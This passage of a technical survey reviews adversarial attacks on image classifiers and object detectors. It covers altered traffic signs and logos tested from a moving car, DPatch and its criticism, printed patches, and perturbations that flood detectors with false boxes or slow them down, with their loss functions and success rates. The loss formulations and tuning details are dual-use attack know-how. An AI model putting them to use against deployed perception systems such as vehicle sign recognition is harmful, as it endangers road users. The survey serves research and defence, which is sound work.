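The researchers then tested the same examples on a second classifier with a different structure, trained on the same pictures. Only 14.28% of the logos and 3.33% of the blank discs succeeded against it.

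### Tests from a moving car

For the road tests, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two examples of each kind that had done well in simulation and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at roughly 16 km/h. The program reported the target sign in 52.50% of the counted frames for the logo, 96.51% for the blank disc with a filled-in shape, and 92.82% for an altered traffic sign. *Rogue Signs* gave slightly different figures for the same kind of test, 56.60% for the logo and 95.24% for the disc. The summary of *DARTS* mentions success rates of over 90%, which is true of the discs and the altered traffic signs but not of the logos.

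The blank discs did worst on image files but best on the road because the road test used a disc that the researchers had picked for its robustness. The 96.51% is for that one disc, while the 29.44% covers all 180. An attacker can pick a disc the same way, so the road figure is a fair estimate of what a chosen disc can do, but it doesn't show how often the method produces one that robust.

The introduction to *DARTS* describes the attack's success rate as a share of all frames, but the formula in the results section divides by only the frames in which the circle finder found the sign. If the finder picks out a logo in 40 of 100 frames and the classifier gives the target label in 21 of those 40, the rate is 52.5%, although the program reports the false sign in only 21% of all frames. Eykholt and colleagues counted all frames.

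The researchers also ran the road videos through the second classifier. The disc did as well as before, at 97.71%, but the logo fell from 52.50% to zero. A different logo, which had reached 47.43% on the original classifier, reached 32.73% on the second. These results show that attacks can transfer between classifiers on the road, but the researchers tested too few signs to establish how often this happens.

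*DARTS* includes another method that needs no computed pattern. A lenticular print, like the ridged postcards whose picture changes when they tilt, can show one image to a driver and another to a camera mounted at a different height. In an indoor test with three such prints, the program gave each the label of whichever sign was visible from the camera's position. Each print switched between two real traffic signs. The researchers suggest making prints that switch from a logo to a sign, but this test did not include one. The classifier's label is correct in this attack, because the camera does capture a picture of a traffic sign.

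### Retraining the classifier

Sitawarin and colleagues tried one countermeasure, adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from both altered and ordinary pictures. Their own attack took about a minute to compute each altered picture, which was too slow for training, so they used the single-gradient-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues instead. The retrained classifier was slightly less accurate on ordinary signs, at 96.37%, but white-box attacks on it succeeded far less often.

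| Starting picture | Original classifier | Second classifier | Retrained classifier | Road test, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 85.71% | 14.28% | 11.42% | 52.50% |
| Blank disc | 29.44% | 3.33% | 6.67% | 96.51% |
| High-resolution traffic sign | 54.34% | 7.14% | 2.53% | 92.82% |

The first three columns of figures are for image files, and the road test used the original classifier. Retraining helped against every kind of example, but less when the attack started from outside the training data. Attacks starting from logos succeeded about 1.6 times as often as those starting from high-resolution traffic signs before retraining, and about 4.5 times as often afterwards. This may be because the classifier was retrained on altered traffic signs but not on altered logos, though 11.42% of 140 logos is only 16 examples.

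### Low scores and unstable labels

The main observation in both papers is that the circle finder constantly picks up unaltered logos, but they do little harm under ordinary conditions. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that the classifier usually assigns low confidence to such a logo, and that the label it assigns changes from frame to frame as the angle and background change. The classifier labeled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the program rejected it. A designer can therefore filter out most logos with a high confidence threshold, a rule that successive frames must agree, or both.

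To check this, the researchers made 100 random views of each logo. The unaltered logos received several different labels, with low average confidence, while genuine traffic signs received the right label almost every time, with a probability near 1. Like the genuine signs, the altered logos received a consistent label with high confidence. This happens because the attack optimises for high confidence, through $K$, and for the same label in every view, by averaging over random views. A filter therefore cannot use low confidence or inconsistent labels to recognise the altered logos as errors.

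The blank discs were an exception. The classifier gave high confidence even to plain discs, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them without any attack. Their labels depended heavily on orientation and brightness, however, so an attacker who put up a plain disc could not choose which sign the classifier would report. Only a check for agreement between frames was of any use against these plain discs. The attack made the labels more stable and let the attacker choose them.

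The evidence against the threshold is stronger than the evidence against frame agreement, because Sitawarin and colleagues did not test a version of the program that required frames to agree. They expected their signs to pass such a check, and the disc, at 96.51%, very probably would. The logo, at 52.50%, would barely pass a simple majority vote and would fail a stricter rule.

### Confidence as a filter in later tests

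Some of the same researchers later tested filters meant to catch unfamiliar pictures. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attack used altered pictures from outside the collection. Before they were altered, the classifier's average confidence on these pictures was 0.53, compared with 0.99 on CIFAR-10 pictures. Altering them raised it to 1.00.

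ODIN, one of the filters they tested, adjusts the picture and the scores to widen this gap in confidence before applying a threshold. It caught more than 78% of unaltered outside pictures. When Sehwag and colleagues altered photographs from the internet, it missed 81.6% of them, and 98.7% when the permitted change was twice as large. It failed because it measures the same quantity that the attacker maximises. Altered random noise got past ODIN less often on the network in the main test, but nearly all of it got through on another network.

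After adversarial training, the gap in success rates between attacks starting from different kinds of image was also larger than the logo results indicated. The classifier was trained with many small gradient steps, a stronger method than the single step in *DARTS*. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 pictures, 54.9% when they started from photographs of other subjects, and 87.9% when they started from random noise. Adding a "background" class trained on 5,000 outside pictures and their altered versions cut the success rate for one source of photographs from 44.9% to 7.4%. The sign classifier in *DARTS* had no such class.

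The problem also affected a classifier that the researchers had not trained themselves, the commercial content-moderation service Clarifai. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 harmless pictures that Clarifai had rated "safe". In a black-box attack that took about 3,000 queries on average, they made the service assign all 30 to categories such as "explicit" or "drugs", with a mean confidence of 0.7.

Plain confidence is still a poor filter against an attacker. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) measured how often a filter gives a random ordinary picture a better score than a random outside one, where 50% is chance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier under their strongest attack, confidence alone scored 3.76%, which means the classifier was nearly always more confident about the altered outside pictures than about the ordinary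 ones. Also considering how steady the confidence stayed under random noise raised the score to 52.65%. That is still about the level of guessing, even though the attack in this test targeted the confidence and not its steadiness.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a filter that checks whether a classifier's label and confidence survive mild changes such as a slight rotation or blur. An attacker who included this check in the objective could make altered pictures more stable under these changes than unaltered ones, but only 6% to 9% of these attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% to 100% when the attacker ignored the check. In *DARTS*, by contrast, most of the altered logos kept the wrong label through random changes of view.

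The size of the change probably explains much of this difference. Kalita and Singh let each pixel change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, while many changes in *DARTS* were several times larger, with a typical limit of about 30%. Kalita and Singh also started from pictures that had a correct label, which the attack had to overcome in every view, whereas a logo has no correct label. They tried only one objective of this kind, so a better one might achieve both aims even with small changes.

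## A patch reported as the only object in the picture

The Creation Attack adds a stop sign to whatever else the detector reports. Two months before Eykholt and colleagues presented it, *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) described a more ambitious attack, which uses a small square patch computed so that a detector reports it as, for example, a television and stops reporting everything else in the picture. DPatch therefore makes the detector report a false object and also hides the real ones, and the score that made it known mostly measures how well it hides them.

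### Training on a false annotation

An earlier patch, made at Google in 2017, caused image classifiers to label a scene "toaster" whenever it was visible. Liu and colleagues pasted that patch into a picture and ran Faster R-CNN on the result, and the detector still found all the objects. A patch can change a classifier's single label by outweighing the rest of the scene, but Faster R-CNN scores about 20,000 regions, far more than that patch could influence.

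DPatch uses the loss that detectors are trained with, which measures how far a detector's output is from a picture's annotation, a list of the true boxes and their classes. Liu and colleagues pasted a patch of random pixels into each training picture and replaced the annotation with a single entry, the patch's own rectangle and a class of their choice. For a patch 40 pixels square in the top left corner, labelled as a person, the entry is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], where 15 is the code for "person". The new annotation leaves out any real people, dogs or cars, so reporting them increases the loss.

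The program then adjusts the pixels of the patch:

$$\hat P = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\big].$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $P$ into picture $x$ at position $s$, $y_t$ is the chosen class, $B_t$ is the patch's rectangle, and $L$ is the detector's training loss. The loss is lowest when the detector reports a television exactly where the patch is and nothing elsewhere.

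Liu and colleagues also made an untargeted version, meant only to disable the detector. Their formula maximises the loss on the true annotation, but their description of the training again uses the patch's rectangle as the annotation, with the class code 0. The formula and the description define different attacks, which matters for the later criticism.

### The published results

The television patch was 20 pixels square and sat in the top left corner. In four example pictures, Faster R-CNN reported a television there and no other object, with a probability of 0.997 in one picture and 1.000 in the other three. On the full test set of Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, mAP fell from 75.10% to 0.98%. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the detector found the false television in the test set.

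Other classes worked less well. A patch designed to be detected as a cow lowered mAP to 0.38%, but a bicycle patch left it at about 25% and a boat patch at 33.5%. With the bicycle patch, the detector reported the right class but drew the box in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues counted this as a success because they aimed to disable the detector, not to have it locate the patch.

The printed figures are slightly inconsistent, though all of them show a collapse in detection performance. The text gives an mAP of 0 for the untargeted attack on both detectors, but the class scores in the tables average 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.4% for YOLO. The class scores for the television patch average 1.4%, not the reported 0.98%.

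The patches also worked well on detectors other than the ones they were computed for. A patch computed for YOLO cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 1.72%, and one computed for Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of YOLO to 0.02%. ShapeShifter's signs, by contrast, had hardly worked on other detectors.

### Colours that no picture can hold

A year later, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out that Liu and colleagues had not kept the colours of their patches within the permitted range. On a scale where 0 is none of a colour and 1 is the maximum, the optimisation could produce values such as 7 or −3. A network can still compute with these values, so the attack works in computation, but the patch can't be stored in an image file or printed. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) repeat the criticism in their survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in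 Vision-Based Tasks*.

Extreme pixel values help the attacker. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, a pixel seven times as bright as white shifts a raw score about seven times as much as a white pixel does. Extreme values may also partly explain the strong transfer, though nobody tested that separately.

Lee and Kolter reran the attack on YOLO v3, using COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 classes. They compared it with their own patch. The table gives mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001.

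| Patch | Colours unrestricted | Colours kept in range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| DPatch | 9.21% | 39.6% |
| Lee and Kolter's | 0.25% | 13.8% |

The two columns differ in more than colour, so the limit on colours may not explain the whole rise in mAP from 9.21% to 39.6%. In the unrestricted test, the patch was always 120 by 120 pixels and in the top left corner. In the other test, its position, size, angle and brightness varied at random, which makes any attack harder. Lee and Kolter's own patch still brought mAP down to 13.8% under the same conditions. They judged DPatch with valid colours to be only marginally better than a random image.

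Their comparison is of the untargeted attack on YOLO v3. They did not repeat the television test on Faster R-CNN, so their figures do not show how a television patch with valid colours would have performed on that detector.

### Reporting the patch along with everything else

Lee and Kolter attribute the weak result to the false annotation. YOLO's loss has separate parts for the box, the objectness and the class, and the box and class parts apply only in cells where the annotation places an object. Under DPatch, that is only the cell containing the patch. If the detector still reports a dog on the other side of the picture, the loss penalises the objectness of the dog's box but not its position or class. Once the detector recognises the patch, most of the loss is gone, and hiding the dog would reduce it only a little further.

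Lee and Kolter offered this as a suspicion and did not test it separately. But they observed that the detector often reported the patch with high confidence without losing its other detections. DPatch with valid colours could therefore still produce false detections. It scored so badly because it was poor at hiding real objects. Lee and Kolter give no figure for how often the detector reported the patch.

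For their own patch $\delta$ they dropped the false annotation, kept the true one $y$, and raised the loss $J$ on it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $h$ is the detector, $t$ is a random change of view, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every colour between 0 and 1. Each cell that overlaps a real object now contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses all the real objects. Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. YOLO v3 then stopped reporting other objects in view, although distant ones were harder to suppress.

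This is a vanishing attack, but it may also have produced false detections. The finished patch contained zebra stripes, and at the lowest threshold zebras had the worst score of all 80 classes, at 1.27%. It is unclear from the published scores whether the detector missed the real zebras or reported the patch as a zebra in many pictures, which would have sharply lowered the precision for that class.

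### What a fall in mAP leaves open

Suppose a perfect detector runs on 1,000 pictures that contain 50 televisions in total, and a patch makes it report a false television in every picture, with higher confidence than any real one. The detector still finds all 50 real televisions, but its precision at full recall is 50/1,050, and the average precision for televisions falls from 100% to 4.8%. If the 19 other classes are unaffected, mAP falls only to 95.2%. An attack that hides 5% of the objects in each class and adds no false ones gives nearly the same mAP.

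The same arithmetic applies to the DPatch result. Without the patch, Faster R-CNN scored 73.7% on televisions, so false televisions could have lowered the average over 20 classes by at most 3.7 points. The average fell by 74.1 points, so at least 70 came from the other 19 classes, where the detector must have missed, misplaced or mislabelled real objects. The drop to 0.98% is therefore evidence of vanishing. The evidence for the false television is mainly the four example pictures.

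Individual class scores can be more informative than their average. Dogs, people and sofas each scored 9.09%, or one eleventh, under the television patch. Pascal VOC 2007 averages precision over eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1. A class scores one eleventh when the detector's top-ranked report is correct but the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects in that class.

False objects can also leave mAP unchanged. In a test case from *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), a detector finds the only object in a picture and then reports it repeatedly. mAP stays at 100% because the calculation ignores detections after full recall. *BadDet* (2022) describes an attack planted during training that makes a detector report objects that are not there, and mAP stayed close to normal. A survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), describes whole-picture attacks that add phantom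 boxes but preserve the real detections, so there is no collapse in accuracy to reveal them.

The opposite error occurs in tests of vanishing attacks. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) notes that a detector may report fake faces on a patch meant to hide real ones. These false detections lower the average precision, which makes the attack look better even though the attacker wanted no faces reported.

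*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which mAP drops to nearly zero while the detector still finds every person. The patch breaks one good box into several small ones, and each counts as a false detection because it overlaps the true box too little. The paper proposes counting the pictures in which at least one person has no overlapping box. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Of two patches made with an older method and tested on YOLO v3, one cut mAP further, to 28.3%, but hid a person in only 36% of pictures, while the other cut mAP to 35.1% and hid a person in 58%.

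### Counting the false objects

A claim of fabrication needs its own count. Chow and colleagues define the success rate of a fabrication attack as the share of test pictures in which the detector reports additional false objects, and they use separate rates for vanishing and mislabelling. A plain total of detections would not be enough. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, score each picture by

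$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{N_{\text{patch}}}{N_{\text{white}}}\right),$$

where $N_{\text{patch}}$ is the number of objects reported with the computed patch and $N_{\text{white}}$ the number with a plain white one. If the computed patch hides two of four objects and adds two false ones, the total is still four and the score is zero.

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) had already introduced a direct count for printed patches in *APRICOT*. They made 60 patches meant to produce false detections of objects such as apples, clocks and people, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places. A patch succeeds if the detector draws a box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. The researchers discard boxes more than twice the size of the patch, because such a box may correctly mark a larger object that the patch is on, such as a bench.

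When patches computed for the same Faster R-CNN were pasted into image files, the detector reported some object on the patch in 89% of cases and the intended object in 50%. In the photographs, the rates were 43% and 17%. Braunegg and colleagues did not test plain cards of the same shape, so the "some object" figures lack a baseline. Their detectors often reported square patches as televisions or books and round ones as frisbees or doughnuts, and might have done the same with ordinary coloured cards. A white patch like the one Pavlitskaya and colleagues used to measure vanishing would have been a suitable control.

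Recent work is uneven in what it counts. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, treat hiding, creating and altering products as three attacks with separate objectives. To create one, they minimise

$$1-\max\big(y_{\text{obj}}\cdot y^{t}_{\text{cls}}\big),$$

where $y_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness of a box and $y^{t}_{\text{cls}}$ its probability for the wanted product. Unlike DPatch's loss, this objective is indifferent to the rest of the picture. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), on radar images, sorts failures into lower confidence, false alarms and missed objects. But the main results of a large benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, concern patches that hide people, and attacks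 that make objects appear are left to the supplement.

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on 873 of the APRICOT photographs. Without the defence, three detectors reported some object on the patch in 42.4% of the photographs and the intended object in 8.2%. With it, the rates fell to 24.8% and 1.3%. Another defence in the comparison painted the patches black, and Faster R-CNN and a second detector still reported objects on some of the black shapes. Part of the 42.4% may therefore be due to the patch's shape rather than its computed pattern, so the 8.2% is a safer estimate of the attack's success. The paper also calculated mean average precision (mAP) with the patch entered as the true object, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

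## Small changes to every pixel that fill a picture with false objects

An attacker who can edit the image file, or tamper with the data between the camera and the detector, can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, instead of heavily changing one part of the scene with a patch. False objects can then appear anywhere in the picture. Starting in 2019, researchers used such changes first to make detectors report many false objects and later to slow detectors down.

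### Raising the detector's own training loss

DPatch lowers a detector's training loss on a false annotation. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, went the other way and raised the loss on an annotation that is roughly right. For this they used the detector's own report on the unaltered picture, so the attack needs no human labels. (The name is short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient".)

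For YOLO v3, the loss is

$$L=\sum_i \mathbb{1}_i\,\ell(1,C_i)+\lambda_{\text{noobj}}\sum_i(1-\mathbb{1}_i)\,\ell(0,C_i)+\lambda_{\text{loc}}L_{\text{loc}}+L_{\text{prob}}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the objectness of box $i$, and $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if the annotation assigns an object to that box and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\ell(1,C)=-\log C$ is small when a box with an object has high objectness, and $\ell(0,C)=-\log(1-C)$ is small when an empty box has low objectness. The last two terms compare positions, sizes and classes with the annotation, and only boxes with an object contribute to them. The two $\lambda$ are fixed weights.

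Training changes the network to lower $L$. The fabrication attack changes the picture to raise it:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\hat O(x_0))\big),$$

where $\hat O(x_0)$ is the detector's report on the original picture $x_0$ and $\alpha$ is the step size.

A picture with three objects puts three boxes in the first sum and the other 10,644 in the second. For an empty box, $-\log(1-C)$ is 0.05 at an objectness of 0.05 and 4.6 at 0.99, so raising the loss means raising the objectness of thousands of empty boxes. The derivative of this penalty with respect to a box's raw score, before the logistic curve, equals $C$. It is therefore thirty times as large for a box at 0.3 as for a box at 0.01, and it grows as the objectness rises. Boxes that already have a little objectness probably cross the threshold first.

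The first sum works against the purpose in the attack's name, because raising $-\log C$ lowers the objectness of real objects, as a vanishing attack does. Lee and Kolter's patch raised the same kind of loss, and the detector stopped reporting the real objects in view. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues restated the objective with the image annotated as containing no objects, so every box belongs to the second sum and no term lowers the objectness of real objects.

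They kept nearly the same objective but renamed it the untargeted attack. Its effects varied from picture to picture. In three of four examples, Faster R-CNN reported false objects and none of the real ones. In the fourth, which showed two cats, it reported nothing.

### What TOG achieved

Chow and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The program changed the values in 10 steps of 0.008, so a value that moved in the same direction each time reached the limit on the fourth step. The table gives mAP before and after the fabrication attack. SSD is another family of one-pass detectors, and the number after the name is the picture size in pixels.

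| Detector and pictures | First paper | Later paper, restated objective |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3, Pascal VOC | 83.43% → 1.41% | 83.43% → 0.25% |
| SSD300, Pascal VOC | 78.09% → 7.34% | 76.11% → 0.57% |
| SSD512, Pascal VOC | 79.83% → 8.34% | 79.83% → 0.50% |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | not tested | 67.37% → 1.24% |
| YOLO v3, COCO | 54.89% → 5.89% | 54.16% → 1.46% |

The new objective looks better, but some of the scores on unaltered images differ too, so the detectors were not all the same and the results are not directly comparable. The later paper also reports figures for the untargeted attack on the same detectors: 0.56% for YOLO v3 on Pascal VOC, 0.86% for SSD300 and 2.64% for Faster R-CNN. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the change of objective.

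A collapse in mAP was poor evidence of false objects for DPatch, because its false televisions could account for only a few points. TOG's false objects can belong to any class, so they could cause the whole collapse. If a detector finds the one real dog in each picture but also reports 50 false dogs there with higher confidence, its precision for dogs is at most 1/51, about 2%. Chow and colleagues also counted the reported objects, and found that the fabrication attack drastically increased the number for YOLO v3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN at every detection threshold they tried.

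The attack has to start over for each picture. On a desktop graphics card, this took 0.93 seconds per picture for YOLO v3, including 0.03 seconds for detection. That is too slow to keep up with live video.

The effect of the perturbations also depends heavily on the detector. With the untargeted version, pictures made for SSD300 lowered the mAP of YOLO v3 from 83.43% to 56.87%, while pictures made for Faster R-CNN left SSD300 at 75.80%, almost its normal score. On pictures made for YOLO v3 itself, its mAP recovered to 25.26% when it processed them at 352 pixels instead of 416. A perturbation can also cause a different error on another detector. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a picture altered to make SSD300 mislabel a person and a bicycle made SSD512 report extra objects.

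### Choosing which object appears

TOG's fabrication attack gives the attacker no say in what the false objects are. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, wanted a chosen object, such as a cat, to appear even in a picture where the detector finds nothing. Instead of the output scores, they targeted the features, which are the numbers that the inner layers of the network compute from the picture. Their program takes a second picture that does show a cat and alters the first until its features resemble the cat's:

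$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_i\big|\,w_i\cdot(v_i^{\text{adv}}-v_i^{g})\,\big|^2.$$

$v_i^{\text{adv}}$ is one channel of the altered picture's features, $v_i^{g}$ is the same channel for the cat picture, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature grid. The weights $w_i$ focus the comparison on the cat rather than its background. They are large for channels that raise the "cat" score and at places where the cat picture strongly activates the channel. The weights raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 26.3% to 42.1%.

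The main test used 1,000 COCO pictures, eight target classes, a pixel-change limit of 16/255 and a detection threshold of 0.5. The attack made YOLOv5 report the chosen object in 99.8% of cases and Faster R-CNN in 42.1%. On driving pictures, the rates were 98.3% for YOLOv5 and 90.5% for Faster R-CNN. With the limit halved to 8/255, the same as TOG's, the success rate on the COCO pictures was still 96.1% for YOLOv5 but only 8.0% for Faster R-CNN.

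Zhang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any picture. On 200 COCO pictures not used to compute them, the patterns succeeded 78.8% of the time on YOLOv5 and 42.6% on Faster R-CNN. When the researchers amplified the patterns, the rough outline of the target object was visible. All of these were white-box tests.

For comparison, they adapted TOG to raise the objectness and the probability of the chosen class together. The adapted attack succeeded 17.2% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 0.2% on YOLOv5. They suspect that the two aims conflict in a one-pass detector like YOLOv5, which computes both scores in the same layer. That would fit the results of the Creation Attack, which raised the two scores in turn and worked on a one-pass detector. The 0.2% does not measure the success of TOG's original fabrication attack, which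 did not target a particular class.

### Boxes too small to overlap

NMS limits TOG because it still removes false boxes that overlap heavily with others of the same class. In *Daedalus*, Wang and colleagues try to remove this limit by raising the confidence of YOLO v3's boxes and shrinking them until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps them.

They tried three loss functions. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ for its width and height, $W$ and $H$ for those of the picture, and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the centres of two boxes. For a single class under attack, the functions are

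$$f_1=\mathbb{E}_i\big[(c_i-1)^2+\mathbb{E}_j\,\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}\big],$$

$$f_2=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[(c_i-1)^2+\Big(\frac{w_ih_i}{WH}\Big)^2+\mathbb{E}_j\frac{1}{d_{ij}^2}\Big],$$

$$f_3=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[(c_i-1)^2+\Big(\frac{w_ih_i}{WH}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the boxes of that class. All three push the confidence towards 1. The first also lowers the overlap of every pair of boxes directly. The second shrinks the boxes and moves their centres apart, and the third only shrinks them.

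Shrinking the boxes is enough to stop NMS from removing them. In the earlier example, NMS dropped one of two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres were 20 pixels apart. If both boxes shrink to 10 by 10 pixels and their centres stay where they are, a gap of 10 pixels opens between them. Their IoU is then 0, so NMS keeps both.

The third function also takes less computation because it doesn't involve pairs of boxes, and 10,647 boxes can form up to 57 million pairs. Wang and colleagues compared the functions on ten COCO pictures, counting an attack as successful if it cut the loss by a set fraction. All ten attacks with $f_3$ cut the loss by half, compared with four with $f_1$. Seven attacks with $f_3$ cut it by 70%, compared with four with $f_2$ and two with $f_1$. An attack took about 22 minutes per picture with $f_3$ and about 40 with $f_1$, so even $f_3$ is more than a thousand times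 slower than TOG.

### What a false positive rate of 99.9% means

With $f_3$, up to 99.9% of the boxes that YOLO v3 reported were false. Wang and colleagues measured this on 416-by-416-pixel COCO pictures, with an objectness threshold of 0.5 and NMS overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95. They used 10 pictures for each attack strength and 100 for one weak and one strong setting. Even the weakest attack made at least 90% of the boxes false, and all but the weakest settings reduced mAP to zero.

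The raw counts are easier to interpret than the false positive rate. For 100 unaltered pictures, YOLO v3 reported 812 boxes, or about 8 per picture. For the altered versions, it reported 286,469, or about 2,865 per picture. Even if all 812 original boxes had been correct and had remained after the attack, 99.7% of the boxes would still be false. The high rate shows that the detector's output is useless, but not whether it still includes the real objects.

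Some of these boxes are on real objects, because the attack shrinks the boxes there too. A tiny box on the flank of a real dog, for example, counts as false because it overlaps the true box too little. Wang and colleagues define the rate as a measure of redundant boxes that NMS failed to remove. The published pictures show boxes spread over the whole scene, but the paper has no separate count of boxes that contain no object.

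The attack also worked against Soft-NMS, a variant of non-maximum suppression that lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of dropping them. Because the false boxes do not overlap, Soft-NMS does not lower their confidence, and the false positive rate reached 100%.

Wang and colleagues expected a perturbation made for one detector to work poorly on detectors with different networks, so they optimised one on YOLO v3, SSD and RetinaNet, all one-pass detectors, at the same time. They showed examples that flooded all three with false objects. Those three models accounted for 54.9% of the projects in their GitHub survey, but the researchers did not test the perturbation on any other detector.

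They also made printed posters. As in the Creation Attack, the program optimised the pattern over random placements, this time in frames from a video of the scene, and penalised unprintable colours. Indoors, the largest of three posters worked from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away and up to 19.5 degrees to either side. In a simulated stockroom, where a detector was meant to record a laptop and a monitor, posters added false items to the record. The distances and angles come without a success rate, so they can't be compared with the Creation Attack's 25% to 79% of frames. The posters also worked only at closer range than the 10 feet in that test.

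### One perturbation that slows every frame

The main obstacle to attacking live video is the time needed to compute a perturbation for each picture. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed one perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. They also had a different aim, which was to delay the detector while it kept reporting the real objects, so that nobody would notice the attack for some time.

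The network itself does the same number of calculations for every picture of a given size, so a perturbation cannot slow that part. The time for NMS does depend on the picture. If no two boxes overlap, NMS discards none of them and has to compare every pair, so $n$ boxes need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. That is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. (Shapira and colleagues describe the worst case as factorial, but the sum is quadratic, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* also has it.) Graphics processors make many comparisons at once, so the actual delay grows much less steeply.

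The perturbation $P$ minimises a loss with three parts, averaged over many pictures:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{max objects}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}}+\lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}\big].$$

The first part of the loss adds up how far each rejected box falls short of the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, a box with a confidence of 0.05 contributes 0.20. A box over the threshold contributes nothing, so the loss stops raising its confidence, whereas Daedalus keeps pushing every box's confidence towards 1. The second part shrinks the boxes so that NMS cannot discard them. The third rewards boxes that still match the objects the detector found in the unaltered picture.

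Shapira and colleagues computed the perturbation on 1,500 driving pictures and tested it on 500 others. They used the small version of YOLOv5 as the detector and "car" as the class of the false objects. The two attacks in the table differ in their weights, and the second also allows a larger, more visible change.

| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | Time for NMS | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
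| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Keeps real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Delay only | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Random noise of the same size did not make NMS take longer, so the delay comes from the computed pattern. When the loss included the third part, the program put the false cars near the edges of the picture, where driving scenes usually show sky or road. This worked less well on the mixed photographs of Pascal VOC, whose objects have no usual place. A perturbation with the same settings as the second row added only about 3,000 boxes there.

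On video, the attack raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to about 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase, but the attacked videos took about 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%. They ran this test with the delay-only perturbation, which hides most of the real objects. A different perturbation, which keeps 77% of them, lengthened processing by 45%. The same increase on video would mean roughly 36 milliseconds per frame, or 28 frames per second.

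Phantom Sponges is meant to cause delay, but it is also a fabrication attack because its false objects reach the final output. They have to, since the boxes that take NMS the most time are the ones it cannot discard. Shapira and colleagues show pictures full of false detections. They leave it to future work to remove these from the output, which would make the attack harder to notice.

A delay-only pattern made for YOLOv5 added no load to YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. It acted as a vanishing attack on them instead of a fabrication attack, and they reported only 10% and 5%, respectively, of the objects they had found before. A pattern computed on all three models at once did flood all three.

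### Whether the delays matter in practice

Later papers reported larger delays on weaker hardware. In *Overload* (2023), over 90% of the attacked pictures made a small YOLOv5 model pass more than 20,000 false objects to NMS, out of a possible 25,200. The average processing time on a small computer of the kind used in robots was 13 times the normal 16.4 milliseconds. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) applies the idea to cars that share sensor data by radio. Its loss raises scores and discourages large boxes, much like the earlier losses. It also penalises objects at impossible heights, because the receiving software would discard them.

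*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a more recent attack with the same trade-off as Phantom Sponges between slowing the detector and preserving its original detections. The attack raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but kept only 18% of the original detections. A gentler version kept 64% and took 24.0 milliseconds.

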